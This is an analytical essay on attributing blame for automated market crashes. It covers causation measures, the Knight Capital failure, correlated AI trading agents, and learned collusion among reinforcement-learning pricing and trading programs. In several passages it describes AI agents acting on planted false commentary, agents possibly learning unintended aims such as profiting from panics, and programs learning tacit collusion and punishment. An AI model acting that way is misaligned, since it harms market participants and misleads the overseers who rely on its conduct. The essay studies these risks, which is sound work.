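Suppose that 100 identical systems each add 0.009 to g, so that g is 0.9 and the price falls by 10%. If a regulator removes one system, g drops to 0.891 and the price falls by 9.2%. If the regulator removes half of them, the price falls by only 1.8%. Together the systems account for nine of the ten percentage points, even though removing any one of them would reduce the fall by less than one point.

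Suppose we replace ten of the systems with one that reacts ten times as strongly. It adds 0.09 to g, the other 90 add 0.81, and the price again falls by 10%. Every round of selling is the same size as before, so the two price charts are identical. But removing the large system would reduce the fall to 5.3%. Removing any ten systems from the first market would have the same effect, but a regulator might have to deal with ten firms instead of one.

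Nobody could distinguish these two markets from prices alone. A record of orders labelled by trader would make it easy, because in one market a single account would be selling ten times as much as each of the others. That record would identify the most aggressive seller, but investigators would still have to decide how much of the crash to attribute to that seller.

### The but-for test

Courts usually ask whether a harm would have happened without the act in question, as Aldrich and colleagues did with Navinder Sarao's fake orders. The test needs an event that either happens or doesn't, so here a crash means a fall of at least 8%. Without the large system, the price would have fallen by 5.3%, so by this test the system caused the crash. In the market of 100 equal systems, removing any one of them still leaves a fall of 9.2%, so by the same test none of them caused the crash, even though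 removing all of them would have reduced the fall to 1%.

Whether the large system counts as a cause also depends on how big a fall counts as a crash. If a crash is any fall of at least 5%, one would have happened without the large system too, so the system is no longer a cause, even though neither its behaviour nor the market's has changed.

The UK Supreme Court faced the problem of redundant causes in *The Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd and others* (2021), a case about insurance for businesses that lost money in the Covid-19 pandemic. Some policies covered losses from disease near the premises, but the government had imposed restrictions because of cases all over the country, and would have done so without any single local outbreak. The court borrowed an example from the legal scholar Jane Stapleton, in which twenty people push a bus over a cliff when thirteen would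 have been enough. The bus would have fallen without any one of them, so under the but-for test nobody is responsible. The judges thought this absurd and held that an event can cause a loss without being necessary or sufficient for it.

The but-for test also fails when one cause stops another from operating. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, a 2026 paper on explaining automated decisions, describes Alice, who is refused a loan because she is a woman. She also has bad credit, but she is refused before anyone checks it. A man with her credit record would have been refused too, so by the but-for test her sex was not a cause. The same thing could happen in a market if one agent's selling set off a trading halt just before a second agent would have sold enough to set it off.

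The but-for test works much better when every part is necessary. *The Problem of Algorithmic Collisions* (Chiodo and Müller, 2025) describes how two booksellers on Amazon used pricing programs in 2011. One program set its price at 0.9963 times its rival's, and the other at 1.270589 times. Each cycle raised both prices by about 27%, and the price of a book about flies eventually reached $23,698,655.93. Either seller could have stopped this by switching off its program, so both programs were but-for causes. That doesn't make either one faulty. Slightly undercutting a rival is ordinary business, and the other seller may have been planning to buy the cheaper copy and resell it at a profit.

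### Halpern and Pearl's definition

*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) explains a definition of actual causation that deals with redundant causes, which Halpern developed with Judea Pearl, a fellow computer scientist. Actual causation concerns what caused a particular event, such as one crash, rather than whether something like fast trading causes crashes in general. An investigator first writes down the relevant variables and an equation for how each depends on the others. An act is a cause if the outcome depends on it, either in the real situation or after certain permitted changes to the other variables.

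In the market of 100 equal systems, if two of them are switched off, the other 98 still produce a fall of 8.5%, which counts as a crash. If a third is also switched off, the fall is 7.9%, which is too small to count. The crash depends on the third system once the first two are off, so the third system is a cause. Since the same is true of every system, all 100 are causes.

Calling all of them causes does not distinguish large contributions from small ones, so Halpern and Hana Chockler added a degree of responsibility. It equals 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes that would make the outcome depend on the act. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five votes must change before any one voter is decisive, so each voter's degree is 1/6. In the market of equal systems, N is 2, so each system has a degree of 1/3. In the other market, the large system has a degree of 1, while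 the ordinary ones still have 1/3. These degrees are not shares of a total, since a hundred degrees of 1/3 add up to far more than one.

*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) later tightened the rules so that an investigator may hold other variables at their actual values but may not change them. Under the revised definition, none of the 100 systems is a cause by itself. Any three together are a cause, because removing three prevents the crash, so each system is "part of a cause". This version has the advantage of distinguishing a forest fire that needed both lightning and a dropped match from one that either would have started. Halpern writes that he knows of no convincing way to prove any definition right.

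Both versions handle the trading halt sensibly if the model includes whose orders the exchange carried out before it stopped trading. Halpern compares this with a shooting in which two people fired and the side where the bullet entered shows whose shot was fatal. This is a good reason for markets to keep precise order records.

Feedback loops are harder to handle. Halpern restricts the definition to models in which no variable can affect itself through others, but in a crash the price affects selling and selling affects the price. An investigator can meet this restriction by dividing the afternoon into short steps, so that the price at one step affects sales at the next. The investigator must then decide what the other traders would have done if one had not sold. If their sales stay as they were, removing the large system takes away only its own sales, and the fall is still 9.1%. If they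 respond to the higher price, the fall is 5.3%.

*Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, a 2022 paper on groups of agents that act in sequence, argues that when changing an early action would alter the conditions for a later decision, the later action should be treated as a background circumstance and not as part of the same cause. This seems right for trading agents that reacted to an early sale, but applying it requires knowing what information each agent used.

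### Dividing the fall

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a method for dividing a total into shares that add up to the whole, which neither but-for causation nor a degree of responsibility provides. Applied to a market fall, the method treats the systems as if they joined the market one at a time and measures how much each adds to the fall when it joins. A system's Shapley value is the average of what it adds over every possible order of joining.

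In the market of equal systems, each gets a hundredth of the nine points that the loop added, or 0.09 points. The average conceals a huge range. The first system to arrive adds about 0.009 points because it has no others to react to it, while the last adds 0.83. The large system in the other market gets 0.7 points. The methods therefore give very different results for the same crash:

| Measure | One of 100 equal systems | The large system among 90 ordinary ones |
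|---|---|---|
| Reduction in the fall from removing it, if others react | 0.8 points | 4.7 points |
| Reduction if the others' sales stay the same | 0.09 points | 0.9 points |
| Shapley value | 0.09 points | 0.7 points |

Depending on the measure, the large system accounts for 53%, 10% or 8% of the nine points. A regulator deciding whether to ban the system needs the first figure, because it shows how much better the same afternoon would have gone without it. A court dividing damages among firms needs shares that add up to the total, so it can't use the first measure, which would attribute a combined 83 points to the 100 equal systems when there are only nine to divide.

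Shapley values also depend on what counts as one system. In the first market, ten ordinary systems have a combined total of 0.9 points. The single system that replaces them has only 0.7, even though it sells the same amount. Anyone calculating Shapley values for agents built on one model must first decide whether to count them as one system or several.

The calculation is easy here only because g contains everything that matters. For 100 systems that all behave differently, an exact calculation could require the outcome for each of about 10³⁰ possible combinations. Investigators could sample some of these combinations, but they would need a simulation that predicts how traders behave in markets that never existed.

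### Why a share of the cause is not an aim

Suppose the order records show that this was the market with one large system. A bug, a bad instruction or an aim learned in training could each explain the system's aggressive selling. It would sell the same amounts at the same times in all three cases, so every figure in the table would be the same. The methods trace the effects of a system's actions, but whether the system is misaligned depends on why it acted.

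A small share does not clear a system either. One of the 100 equal systems might sell because it has learned to profit from panics, while the other 99 sell to stay within their loss limits, yet its share would be the same as theirs.

Lawyers have long separated whether conduct caused an injury from whether someone is responsible for it. *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics*, a 2022 paper on programming causal judgements, follows the legal scholar Richard Wright in making this distinction. In Halpern's account, blame also depends on what a person knew or should have known. In one of his examples, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, but only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

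An operator who could not have known that 90 other systems would react to the same fall in prices might deserve little blame for a large effect. Knowledge is relevant to misalignment too, since Shah and colleagues' definition excludes harm that a system could not have predicted. But a system can foresee a harm without aiming at it. Investigators would have to test the system or study how it was trained to find out what it was aiming at.

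People also tend to blame whatever was unusual. Halpern notes that investigators of a forest fire normally blame the match and take the oxygen for granted, and that the law treats a seat belt that broke in a crash differently if it met the required standard. In the second market, people would similarly tend to blame the large system and take the 90 ordinary ones for granted. That may be a fair way to decide whom to fine, but it could mislead anyone looking for misalignment, because if many agents had learned the same unintended aim, their behaviour would be common and so look normal.

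### Knight Capital

Sometimes the evidence clearly shows that one firm's system was at fault. On 1 August 2012 the broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after its software flooded the US stock market with unwanted orders for about 45 minutes. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the error back almost a decade.

Knight had an automated router that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In 2003 Knight stopped using one of the router's functions, called Power Peg, but left the code in place. In 2005 its programmers moved the part that counted completed trades and told Power Peg when to stop, without retesting the function. In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the switch that had once turned Power Peg on. A technician missed one of the router's eight servers when copying the new code.

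When trading opened, the eighth server still read the switch the old way. It kept sending orders without checking how many shares it had already bought or sold. The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. In 37 of those stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading while the price moved by more than 10%.

Senior staff saw positions piling up in one of Knight's own accounts as soon as the market opened, so they knew that something was wrong at their firm. Finding the faulty code was harder. Before the opening, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled", but these weren't designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. While trying to fix the problem, Knight made it worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which caused the old function to start on those servers as well.

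This mistake gave investigators something close to an experiment. On the same morning and in the same market, the seven servers with the new code handled orders correctly and the one without it did not. When Knight removed the new code from the seven, they failed in the same way. There is no comparable evidence for the flash crash of 2010.

Other features made the diagnosis easier. Investigators could compare the 212 orders that went in with the millions that came out, without knowing anything about other traders. The fault also didn't depend on how others reacted, since the server would have kept sending orders even in a calm market. In the model's terms, Knight was the source of the initial shock, not one of many contributors to g. Investigators could also read the code to see why the orders never stopped, so they didn't have to infer an aim from the trades.

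Knight agreed to pay $12 million without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) called this its first enforcement action under a rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their market access. The settlement is weak evidence by itself, but because of the evidence from the servers and error messages, the explanation of Knight's failure is far better supported than any account of the 2010 flash crash.

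### Accidents with no single culprit

Even within the firm, the crucial failure could have been leaving the old code in place, moving the counter without a test, reusing the switch, missing a server or ignoring the emails. Knight had also set a $2 million limit on the account where the positions built up, but had not connected it to anything that could stop the orders. The SEC faulted the firm's controls and did not single out the technician.

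The sociologist Charles Perrow described accidents of this kind in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which he wrote after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. He argued that systems are prone to them when they are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts affect each other in ways that its designers did not plan and its operators cannot easily see. In a tightly coupled system, one step follows another so quickly that there is little time or slack to recover. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so people can usually notice a mistake and improvise. When a system has both properties, small failures will sooner or later combine in a way nobody foresaw and spread before anyone understands them.

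Perrow called these accidents normal because they follow from how the system is built, not because they are frequent. At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open while an indicator light led operators to think it had closed. Perrow thought that blaming the operators meant judging them by what people learned only later. He also warned that extra safety devices can add new interactions, and he thought society should abandon nuclear power. Automated markets fit his description well, since programs react to each other within milliseconds and their owners can't see one another's rules.

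Andrew Hopkins, another sociologist, disputed Perrow's main example in *Was Three Mile Island a "Normal Accident"?* (2001). The same kind of valve had stuck open at another American plant in 1977, and operators there had also misread the situation. Engineers had warned about it, but the warning did not reach the staff at Three Mile Island. Hopkins saw the accident as a fairly ordinary management failure that better communication could have prevented. Knight's failure can be described the same way, since the SEC concluded that a second person checking the installation could have prevented it.

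Hopkins's reply is convincing for accidents that had a clear precedent or an easy fix. It is weaker where every firm has checked its own software and the danger comes from how the programs react to each other, as in the market of 100 equal systems. But even there, Perrow's theory can't rule out misalignment, because one of the small failures that combine could be an agent with an unintended aim. Investigators can also find several contributing failures after almost any accident.

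Regulators can still act when no single system is to blame. If an exchange could make every system in the model react 10% less strongly, g would fall from 0.9 to 0.81 and the price would drop by 5.3% instead of 10%. In the second market, removing the large system would give exactly the same protection, but someone would have to know which system to remove.

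## Do AI agents act alike enough to fail together?

The market of 100 equal systems crashed because all of them reacted to a falling price in the same way. Programs written by rival firms would not necessarily react alike, but AI agents might, because many firms build them on the same few models, and developers train those models on overlapping data.

### How much AI agents trade today

So far, few firms let AI agents trade on their own. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said in her June speech *Agents of change* (2026) that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. Her evidence was *AI in Trading* (FMSB, 2026), a review by practitioners from member firms of the Financial Markets Standards Board, an industry body. The review concluded that AI was embedded in firms' processes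 but did not yet deal with the market autonomously, according to Lambert's *AI in Markets* (2026).

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), its fourth survey with the Financial Conduct Authority, provides newer figures. In *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption*, Jakubowski (2026) describes autonomous trading and execution as still limited. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, summarizing a Financial Times report in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), says that 80% of the firms had deployed AI agents but only 2% gave them much autonomy, and that fewer than 10% expected agents to execute trades within a year. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide on trades by itself. Only about 100 firms completed the whole survey, and they reported on themselves.

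In *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, St. Clair (2026) reports that traders mostly expect to keep their jobs for a while because of the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. Some of their bosses are less sure. In *AI could shrink trader roles*, also on Risk.net, one executive wondered about replacing ten traders with eight agents, an AI engineer and a risk manager.

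One survey seems to contradict this. According to CIO Dive, the non-profit Cloud Security Alliance found in June that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those firms gave them autonomy. The discrepancy probably comes from differing definitions of autonomy. An agent is autonomous whether it answers customers or sells a billion dollars of shares without asking anyone, so a survey has to measure the degree of autonomy to distinguish the two.

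The conditions for AI agents to act alike already exist, though. In Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 63% of industry respondents used internal workflows built on other companies' foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks. In the UK survey, outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important, and only 24% of firms said they understood such systems in depth.

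### What correlation does to a crowd of traders

Suppose each of N systems sends one order a minute, with buys counted as positive and sells as negative. Each system's orders average zero and have a standard deviation of σ, which is roughly their typical size. The correlation ρ between two systems' orders is 1 if the orders always match and 0 if they are unrelated.

The variance of the combined order (its standard deviation squared) has two parts. Each system adds σ², for a total of Nσ². Each system also forms a pair with each of the N − 1 others, and these pairings add N(N − 1)ρσ². Taking the square root of the sum gives:

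standard deviation of the combined order = σ√(N(1 + (N − 1)ρ))

If 100 systems trade independently, most of their buying and selling cancels out, and the standard deviation of their combined net trade is only 10σ, where σ is the standard deviation of one system's net trade. If the correlation between each pair of systems is 0.3, the combined figure is about 55σ.

By the same formula, N systems produce swings as large as those of N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent systems trading the same total amount.

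| Correlation ρ | Combined order, 100 systems | Equivalent independent systems | Combined order, 10,000 systems | Equivalent independent systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10σ | 100 | 100σ | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 14σ | 50 | 1,005σ | 99 |
| 0.1 | 33σ | 9.2 | 3,164σ | 10 |
| 0.3 | 55σ | 3.3 | 5,478σ | 3.3 |
| 1 | 100σ | 1 | 10,000σ | 1 |

At a correlation of 0.3, a market gains almost nothing from having 10,000 systems instead of 100, because either group behaves like three or four very large independent traders. A correlation of 0.01 would be hard to notice in any one pair, but among 10,000 systems it makes the combined order ten times as variable as it would be if they acted independently.

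Correlation affects the frequency of extreme events even more. Suppose the orders follow a normal distribution and the market can absorb a combined sale of 100σ in a minute. For 100 independent systems, a larger sale would be a ten-standard-deviation event, which effectively never happens. With a correlation of 0.3 between the systems, it would happen about once every 28 minutes.

These figures describe only the first round of orders, before any feedback loop enlarges them. They also assume a fixed ρ, but agents that disagree on a calm day might all respond the same way to alarming news. Correlation isn't harmful in itself. If shares are too cheap and every agent buys, the price returns to a sensible level sooner.

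### Better models, more similar orders

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) try to distinguish this useful kind of agreement from other kinds. They split each order into a corrective part and a remainder. If an asset worth $120 trades at $100, the corrective part is the buying explained by the $20 gap. The remainder is the agent's response to everything else, such as recent price trends or market commentary. Independent remainders cancel out across many agents, but correlated ones leave a risk that adding more agents cannot remove.

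To measure this correlation, the researchers gave seven language models the same 64 trading scenarios, which varied the gap, the recent trend, the volatility and analysts' views. They averaged each model's five answers to each scenario, removed the part that the gap explained, and compared the remainders for all 21 pairs of models. Pairs that scored higher on general tests of ability were more strongly correlated. Average ability and a shared developer together explained 48% of the variation in correlation between pairs using one measure of ability, and 58% using another. Having the same developer made no significant difference by itself, so buying models from several companies might not add much variety.

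The shared part made up about half of a single model's variance (0.010 out of 0.021), which implies a correlation of nearly 0.5 between models. If the orders of 100 agents were that correlated, their combined standard deviation would be about 70 times that of a single agent.

This figure should be treated with care. The 21 pairs come from only seven models, so each model appears in six pairs, and one unusual model could change the overall pattern. The weakest models may also have given more erratic answers, which would lower their correlation with the others even if they leaned the same way. The method removes only the response to the price gap, so if two models both react sensibly to what analysts say, that still counts as correlation. The models tested were also well behind the strongest ones available at the end of 2026, so applying the finding that similarity grows with ability to those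 stronger models would mean extrapolating far beyond the range tested.

Ross and colleagues then built a simulated market with one asset, whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. They replaced traders who bought and sold at random with copies of the same language model, testing Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite separately. The price followed the true value more closely as the share of AI agents rose. The agents' task was fairly easy, because they received a noisy estimate of that value and only had to act on it.

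In another experiment, each agent also read eight pieces of market commentary every round. When the commentary was mixed and generic, every order moved the price in the right direction. When all eight pieces claimed that the estimate was 25–30% too high, only 68% of Gemini's orders, 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's did. With only AI agents trading, the price was on average five to seven times as far from the true value as in a market of random traders.

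So the same agents steadied the market when their information was good and disrupted it when it was false. But the false commentary also told them to trade on the lower estimate, so the experiment partly tested whether a model will follow instructions planted in what it reads. The experiment had no human traders for comparison, and people might also sell after reading eight unanimous warnings. Each market contained copies of just one model, so the results don't show how much a mixture of models would have helped, a question raised by the measured correlations between models.

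### Copying others and thinking alike

A US Federal Reserve study, *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025), seems to suggest otherwise. It found that AI agents follow the crowd less than professional investors do.

One study repeated a 2009 laboratory experiment with 32 financial professionals in London, replacing the people with four language models. An asset is worth either 0 or 100, and its price starts at 50. Eight traders take turns, and each receives a private signal that is right 70% of the time. A market maker adjusts the price after every trade.

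In one version, the price already reflects everything that past trades reveal, so traders should always follow their own signals. The AI agents did so in 61% of decisions and the professionals in 46%. In another version, the market maker doubts that there is any news and moves the price too slowly. Once enough others have bought, even a trader with a bad signal should buy. The agents still followed their own signals 97% of the time, compared with 51% for the professionals, although following the crowd would have been profitable in more than a third of their decisions.

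Their written reasoning suggests why. In most cases the agents valued the asset from their own signal alone and ignored what others had done. In one session, the price had dropped to 15.52 after four sales in a row. An agent with an unfavorable signal reasoned that a 30% chance of 100 was worth 30, so it bought. It avoided the herd by ignoring the earlier sales, which a careful investor would have treated as evidence.

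Hansen and Lee then guided the agents toward the most profitable choice, and in the version with the slow price they followed the crowd in 47% of decisions. Their average payoff rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency. But the guidance told the agents when following the crowd was the right answer. Simply telling an agent to act as a professional trader who maximises profits made almost no difference. A firm that trained an agent on its trading results might unintentionally produce the same change as the guidance, because the agent could learn from experience when following the crowd is profitable. The low rates of herding in untrained chatbots are therefore a poor guide to how trading firms' agents would behave.

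Herding in this sense means ignoring one's own information to copy others. Agents can also act alike without copying if they respond to the same information in the same way. The experiment largely prevents this by giving each agent a private signal, whereas the agents in Ross and colleagues' market all read the same commentary. Even so, two agents that always follow their private signals have correlated orders (ρ = 0.16), because both signals depend on the same asset value. This kind of agreement is useful because it moves the price closer to the asset's true value.

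One variation did produce a shared failure. Hansen and Lee originally used white to signal good news and blue to signal bad news. When they switched to red for good and green for bad, the reverse of the usual Western convention, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got every decision wrong, buying on bad news and selling on good news, even though the instructions explained the colours. The newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet was unaffected. The Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents all had the same association from training and had not copied one another. A test with the original colours would not have exposed this association.

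Hansen and Lee discuss two other comparisons from 2025. Henning and colleagues ran markets in which language models traded an asset with known dividends and interest rates, and prices stayed close to what the asset was worth. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues asked models to forecast prices in experiments designed for people. The models' forecasts were not strictly rational, but they varied less than human ones.

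Low variation among agents could be good or bad for a market. Bubbles require some people to become far too optimistic, so a crowd of similar, fairly sensible forecasters would be less likely to start one. But a market also needs someone to buy while others are selling, which usually requires disagreement about what the asset is worth. Agents could easily produce fewer bubbles than people do, but worse crashes on the rare occasions when all of them are wrong.

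### Shared views and shared selling rules

Agents that share an opinion about the market do not necessarily sell at the same time. In *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, Kohli (2026) distinguishes shared opinions from simultaneous selling by simulating automated wealth management, in which AI agents invest for millions of clients. The simulated agents follow fixed rules and are not language models. Kohli based the similarity of their views on studies of real AI models, including the one by Ross and colleagues, and the market on the returns of 20 large US companies from 1990 to 2022.

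The average correlation between two agents' views in this model is:

ρ = (1 − h)(c + (1 − c)H)

Here h is the share of the variation in views that comes from each client's own circumstances. Of the rest, c is the share common to all AI providers, and H is the chance that two randomly chosen clients use the same provider. Kohli sets h to 0.4 and c to 0.48. One provider had 80.5% of the world's chatbot use in September 2026, which makes H about 0.66. The correlation is then 0.49, so the whole population of agents has about as much variety of opinion as two independent investors. If every client used a different provider, it would still have only as much as 3.5 independent investors.

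The simulation did not produce the large market-wide losses that the formula alone would imply for such a concentrated industry. When agents managed 5% of the market, their trading pushed the share index down by at least 1.4% in the worst 1% of five-day periods. Replacing the dominant provider with ten equal ones changed this figure by 0.2%, far less than the margin of error.

Kohli argues that opinions mostly affect which shares agents prefer. An agent that turns against one company sells its shares and buys another's, so agents with shared opinions crowd into and out of particular companies without moving the index much. The market-wide selling comes from risk rules. Half of the agents cut their holdings when prices become too volatile, and 30% halve them once a client has lost more than 15%. These rules protect each client, but they make many agents sell across the market at about the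 same time.

Changing the rules helped much more than changing the models. Giving agents different settings for their risk rules reduced losses by 52%, and spreading their trades over five days reduced losses by 24%. Together with a limit on the agents' daily trading, these changes reduced losses by 63%, at no measurable cost to clients.

Kohli's result, like Ross and colleagues', depends partly on the design of the simulated market. Ross and colleagues' simulation has one asset, so a pessimistic agent can only sell it. Kohli's agents can choose among 20 shares, and they mainly act on their opinions by moving money from one share to another. A real panic could resemble either simulation, depending on whether the bad news concerns one company or the whole economy.

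Kohli's model also has a case where shared views do matter. When a falsely pessimistic reading of the news reached only the dominant provider's agents, the index fell by up to 1.05%, compared with 0.19% when it reached one of ten equal providers. When it reached every provider, the index fell by about 1.2%, regardless of how many providers there were. Variety among models therefore protects against an error in one of them, but not against an error in the news they all read.

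In replays of past crises, agents managing 10% of the market made the 2020 crash 8.6 percentage points deeper. They made the 2008 crash slightly less deep, because they sold early and had begun to buy again before the market hit bottom. The effect seems to depend heavily on how fast a crisis develops.

### How far simulated markets resemble real ones

None of these experiments reproduces a market in which firms with money at stake run competing agents. Hansen and Lee say they were not trying to model a realistic market. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that real traders adapt to one another and that their actions change liquidity. Kohli leaves out investors who would anticipate the agents' sales and could soften a fall by buying or deepen it by selling first.

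Real agents might also be less alike than the tested ones. Firms add their own data, instructions and risk limits, and a fund that trades exactly like its rivals has little to offer its clients. But firms also tend to copy whatever has worked, and many of their limits come from similar regulations or standard risk models. The experiments can't show which tendency is stronger. It would help to know how correlated human traders' orders are in the same scenarios. People read the same news too, so a correlation of 0.5 among AI agents would be alarming only if it were well above the human figure.

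Central banks have begun to study this more systematically. In June 2026, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, launched *Project Logos* with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. The project places language-model agents in a simulated market as portfolio managers and compares them with managers that follow fixed rules. The researchers want to see how the agents interpret information, how they respond to limits on what they may hold, and when their decisions become more or less alike. They also plan to test the agents under stressful conditions and try to change their behaviour. The partners intend to publish a report and a working simulation, but BIS lists the project as ongoing and gives no results yet.

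The comparison with rule-following managers is the most promising part of the project. If both kinds of manager sell together under the same risk limits, the limits are the likely cause, as in Kohli's model. If only the language models do, their training is the more likely cause. The project studies how managers divide a portfolio over time, so it may reveal less about a six-minute crash.

### Acting alike without a wrong aim

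Breeden warned that agents responding in similar ways to the same trigger could amplify volatility, especially if their objectives had drifted from the original goals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's errors with the red and green signals do not appear to have come from such drift, since nothing suggests that it was pursuing any aim other than profit.

Suppose investigators find that 20 agents built on one model sold within seconds of each other during a real crash. Copies of the same model reading the same news would probably do this whether or not the model was aligned. Say the chance of this is 80% if the model does what its developer intended and 90% if it has learned to profit from panics. The likelihood ratio is about 1.1, so if the odds that the agents were misaligned were one to ten before the finding, they would rise only to about one to nine.

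Similarity matters more for what investigators can infer from one agent about the others. If 20 firms had trained their agents separately, the agents would be very unlikely to all learn the same unintended aim, and finding it in one would reveal little about the rest. If the agents all ran on the same model, confirming such an aim in one firm's agent would be good reason to expect it in the other 19, unless it came from that firm's own training or instructions.

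## Is learned collusion a fault in the AI or in the market?

Learning programs can come to cooperate, unlike agents that sell together because they all read the same news. Each program competes less aggressively because it has learned that this earns more. Economists call such cooperation collusion when it keeps prices away from their competitive level. In many experiments, programs colluded even though nobody told them to and they had no way to exchange messages. Such collusion is hard to classify as a problem of misalignment or of market structure, because the programs do what their training rewarded, yet their owners may never have wanted it.

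### Two sellers that learned to punish

Much of the later research builds on a 2020 experiment by the economist Emilio Calvano and three colleagues, *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. Two simulated firms sold similar products and set new prices round after round. Each left its pricing to a program that used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and comes to favour those that earn the most. The program keeps a table that estimates what each action is worth in each situation. After every round it revises the entry for the action it has just taken:

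new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this round + δ × best estimate for the next situation)

Here α sets the weight of new experience relative to old, and δ sets the weight of future profit relative to present profit. The program usually picks the action with the highest estimate but sometimes picks one at random, and the random picks become rarer as training goes on.

In Calvano's market, the situation was the prices that both firms had charged in the previous round. After hundreds of thousands of rounds, the programs usually settled on prices well above the competitive level. The researchers then forced one program to undercut the other for a single round. The rival responded by cutting its own price, which made the undercutting unprofitable. Human cartels hold together through the same kind of threat. Over the next several rounds, both programs went back up to the old price.

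Other economists doubted that high prices always reflect a strategy. Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin argued in 2023 that some come from poor exploration, because a program may stop trying price cuts before it learns that they are profitable. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) cites this objection, along with evidence that other learning methods can reach the competitive outcome in some markets where firms choose quantities. If the learning method determines whether prices stay high, the market's incentives can't be the whole explanation.

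Yang (2024), in *AI Coordination and Self-fulfilling Financial Crises*, found Q-learning traders that had learned plainly mistaken strategies. They repeatedly chose whether to join a speculative attack, such as a mass sale of a currency, which pays off only if enough traders take part. When their private information was poor, any one of them could have earned more by attacking more readily. When it was good, they sometimes attacked so readily that their expected profit was negative. Each program estimates the payoff of an action by averaging over past rounds, and those results depend on what the other traders did, so the estimate can stay wrong even after the programs' strategies stop changing.

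Yang's traders could also converge on a crisis when they had no information about the economy, which people in comparable experiments rarely did. So a group of programs can learn to bring down a market together even if none of them has a hidden aim or has found a good strategy.

### Speculators that hold back

Collusion looks different in financial markets, where speculators profit from knowing something others don't. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated such a market with Q-learning programs as the speculators. These programs get some information about an asset's value and decide how much to trade on it. The other participants are a market maker, long-term investors who do not respond to new information, and noise traders, who buy and sell for reasons unrelated to the asset's value.

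An example with invented numbers shows why speculators gain by holding back. Two of them learn that an asset is worth $12 more than its current price, and every thousand shares they buy raises the price by $1. If they buy x₁ and x₂ thousand shares, the first one's profit in thousands of dollars is:

x₁ × (12 − x₁ − x₂)

If each speculator places its best order given the other's, both buy 4,000 shares, the price rises by $8, and each earns $16,000. If they buy only 3,000 shares each, the price rises by $6 and each earns $18,000. But either could earn $20,250 by buying 4,500 while the other still buys 3,000. Cheating therefore gains $2,250 once but loses $2,000 in every later round if it ends the cooperation for good. In that case, cheating is profitable only for a speculator that values a dollar of profit in the next round at less than about 53 cents now.

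The speculators cannot see each other's orders, but they can see the price. When there is little noise trading, they can tell that one of them has cheated if the price rises by $7.50 instead of $6. Under these conditions, the programs learned a price-trigger strategy. Each traded cautiously until the price crossed a threshold, then punished the others by trading aggressively. According to Dou and colleagues, learning this strategy also required a large presence of the long-term investors who do not respond to information.

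Heavy noise trading hides cheating, so threats stop working. The programs nevertheless earned high profits in very noisy markets, and the reason lies in how they update their tables. Say a program correctly estimates that the aggressive order earns $20,250 and the cautious one $18,000. It places the aggressive order, random buying pushes the price up by a further $6.50, and the order loses $9,000. With α at 0.1, and leaving future profit aside, the new estimate is:

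0.9 × 20,250 + 0.1 × (−9,000) = 17,325

After bad luck with the aggressive order, the program rates it below the cautious one and stops placing it. The program updates only its estimate for the action it takes, so the low estimate remains until a random trial corrects it, and such trials become rare. An estimate raised by good luck comes back down because the program keeps placing the order. Large orders are more likely to be wrongly abandoned because they gain and lose more from random price moves than small ones do. When all the speculators become too cautious as a result, they all earn more than they would by competing, although none of them is threatening the others.

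Goldstein, one of the three economists, calls the first route "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity" in *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (2026), a paper for a European Central Bank forum. The programs' profits rose above the competitive level, towards those of a perfect cartel, when noise was low or high, but not in between. Presumably noise in the middle range is too high for threats to work but too low to teach the programs excessive caution.

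Both routes damaged the market. In the example, competing speculators move the price $8 toward its true level and colluding ones move it only $6, leaving an error of $6 instead of $4. Dou and colleagues' simulations also showed lower liquidity, so collusion during calm months could deepen a crash with a different trigger. Investigators who studied only the afternoon of the crash would probably miss the collusion.

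Goldstein argues that these results should carry over to real markets better than results from experiments on people do, because the programs have no information about whether they are in a laboratory. That is true of a Q-learning table, but the main difficulty remains. Rival firms in a real market use different methods and keep changing them, and conditions rarely stay the same long enough to repeat one lesson many thousands of times.

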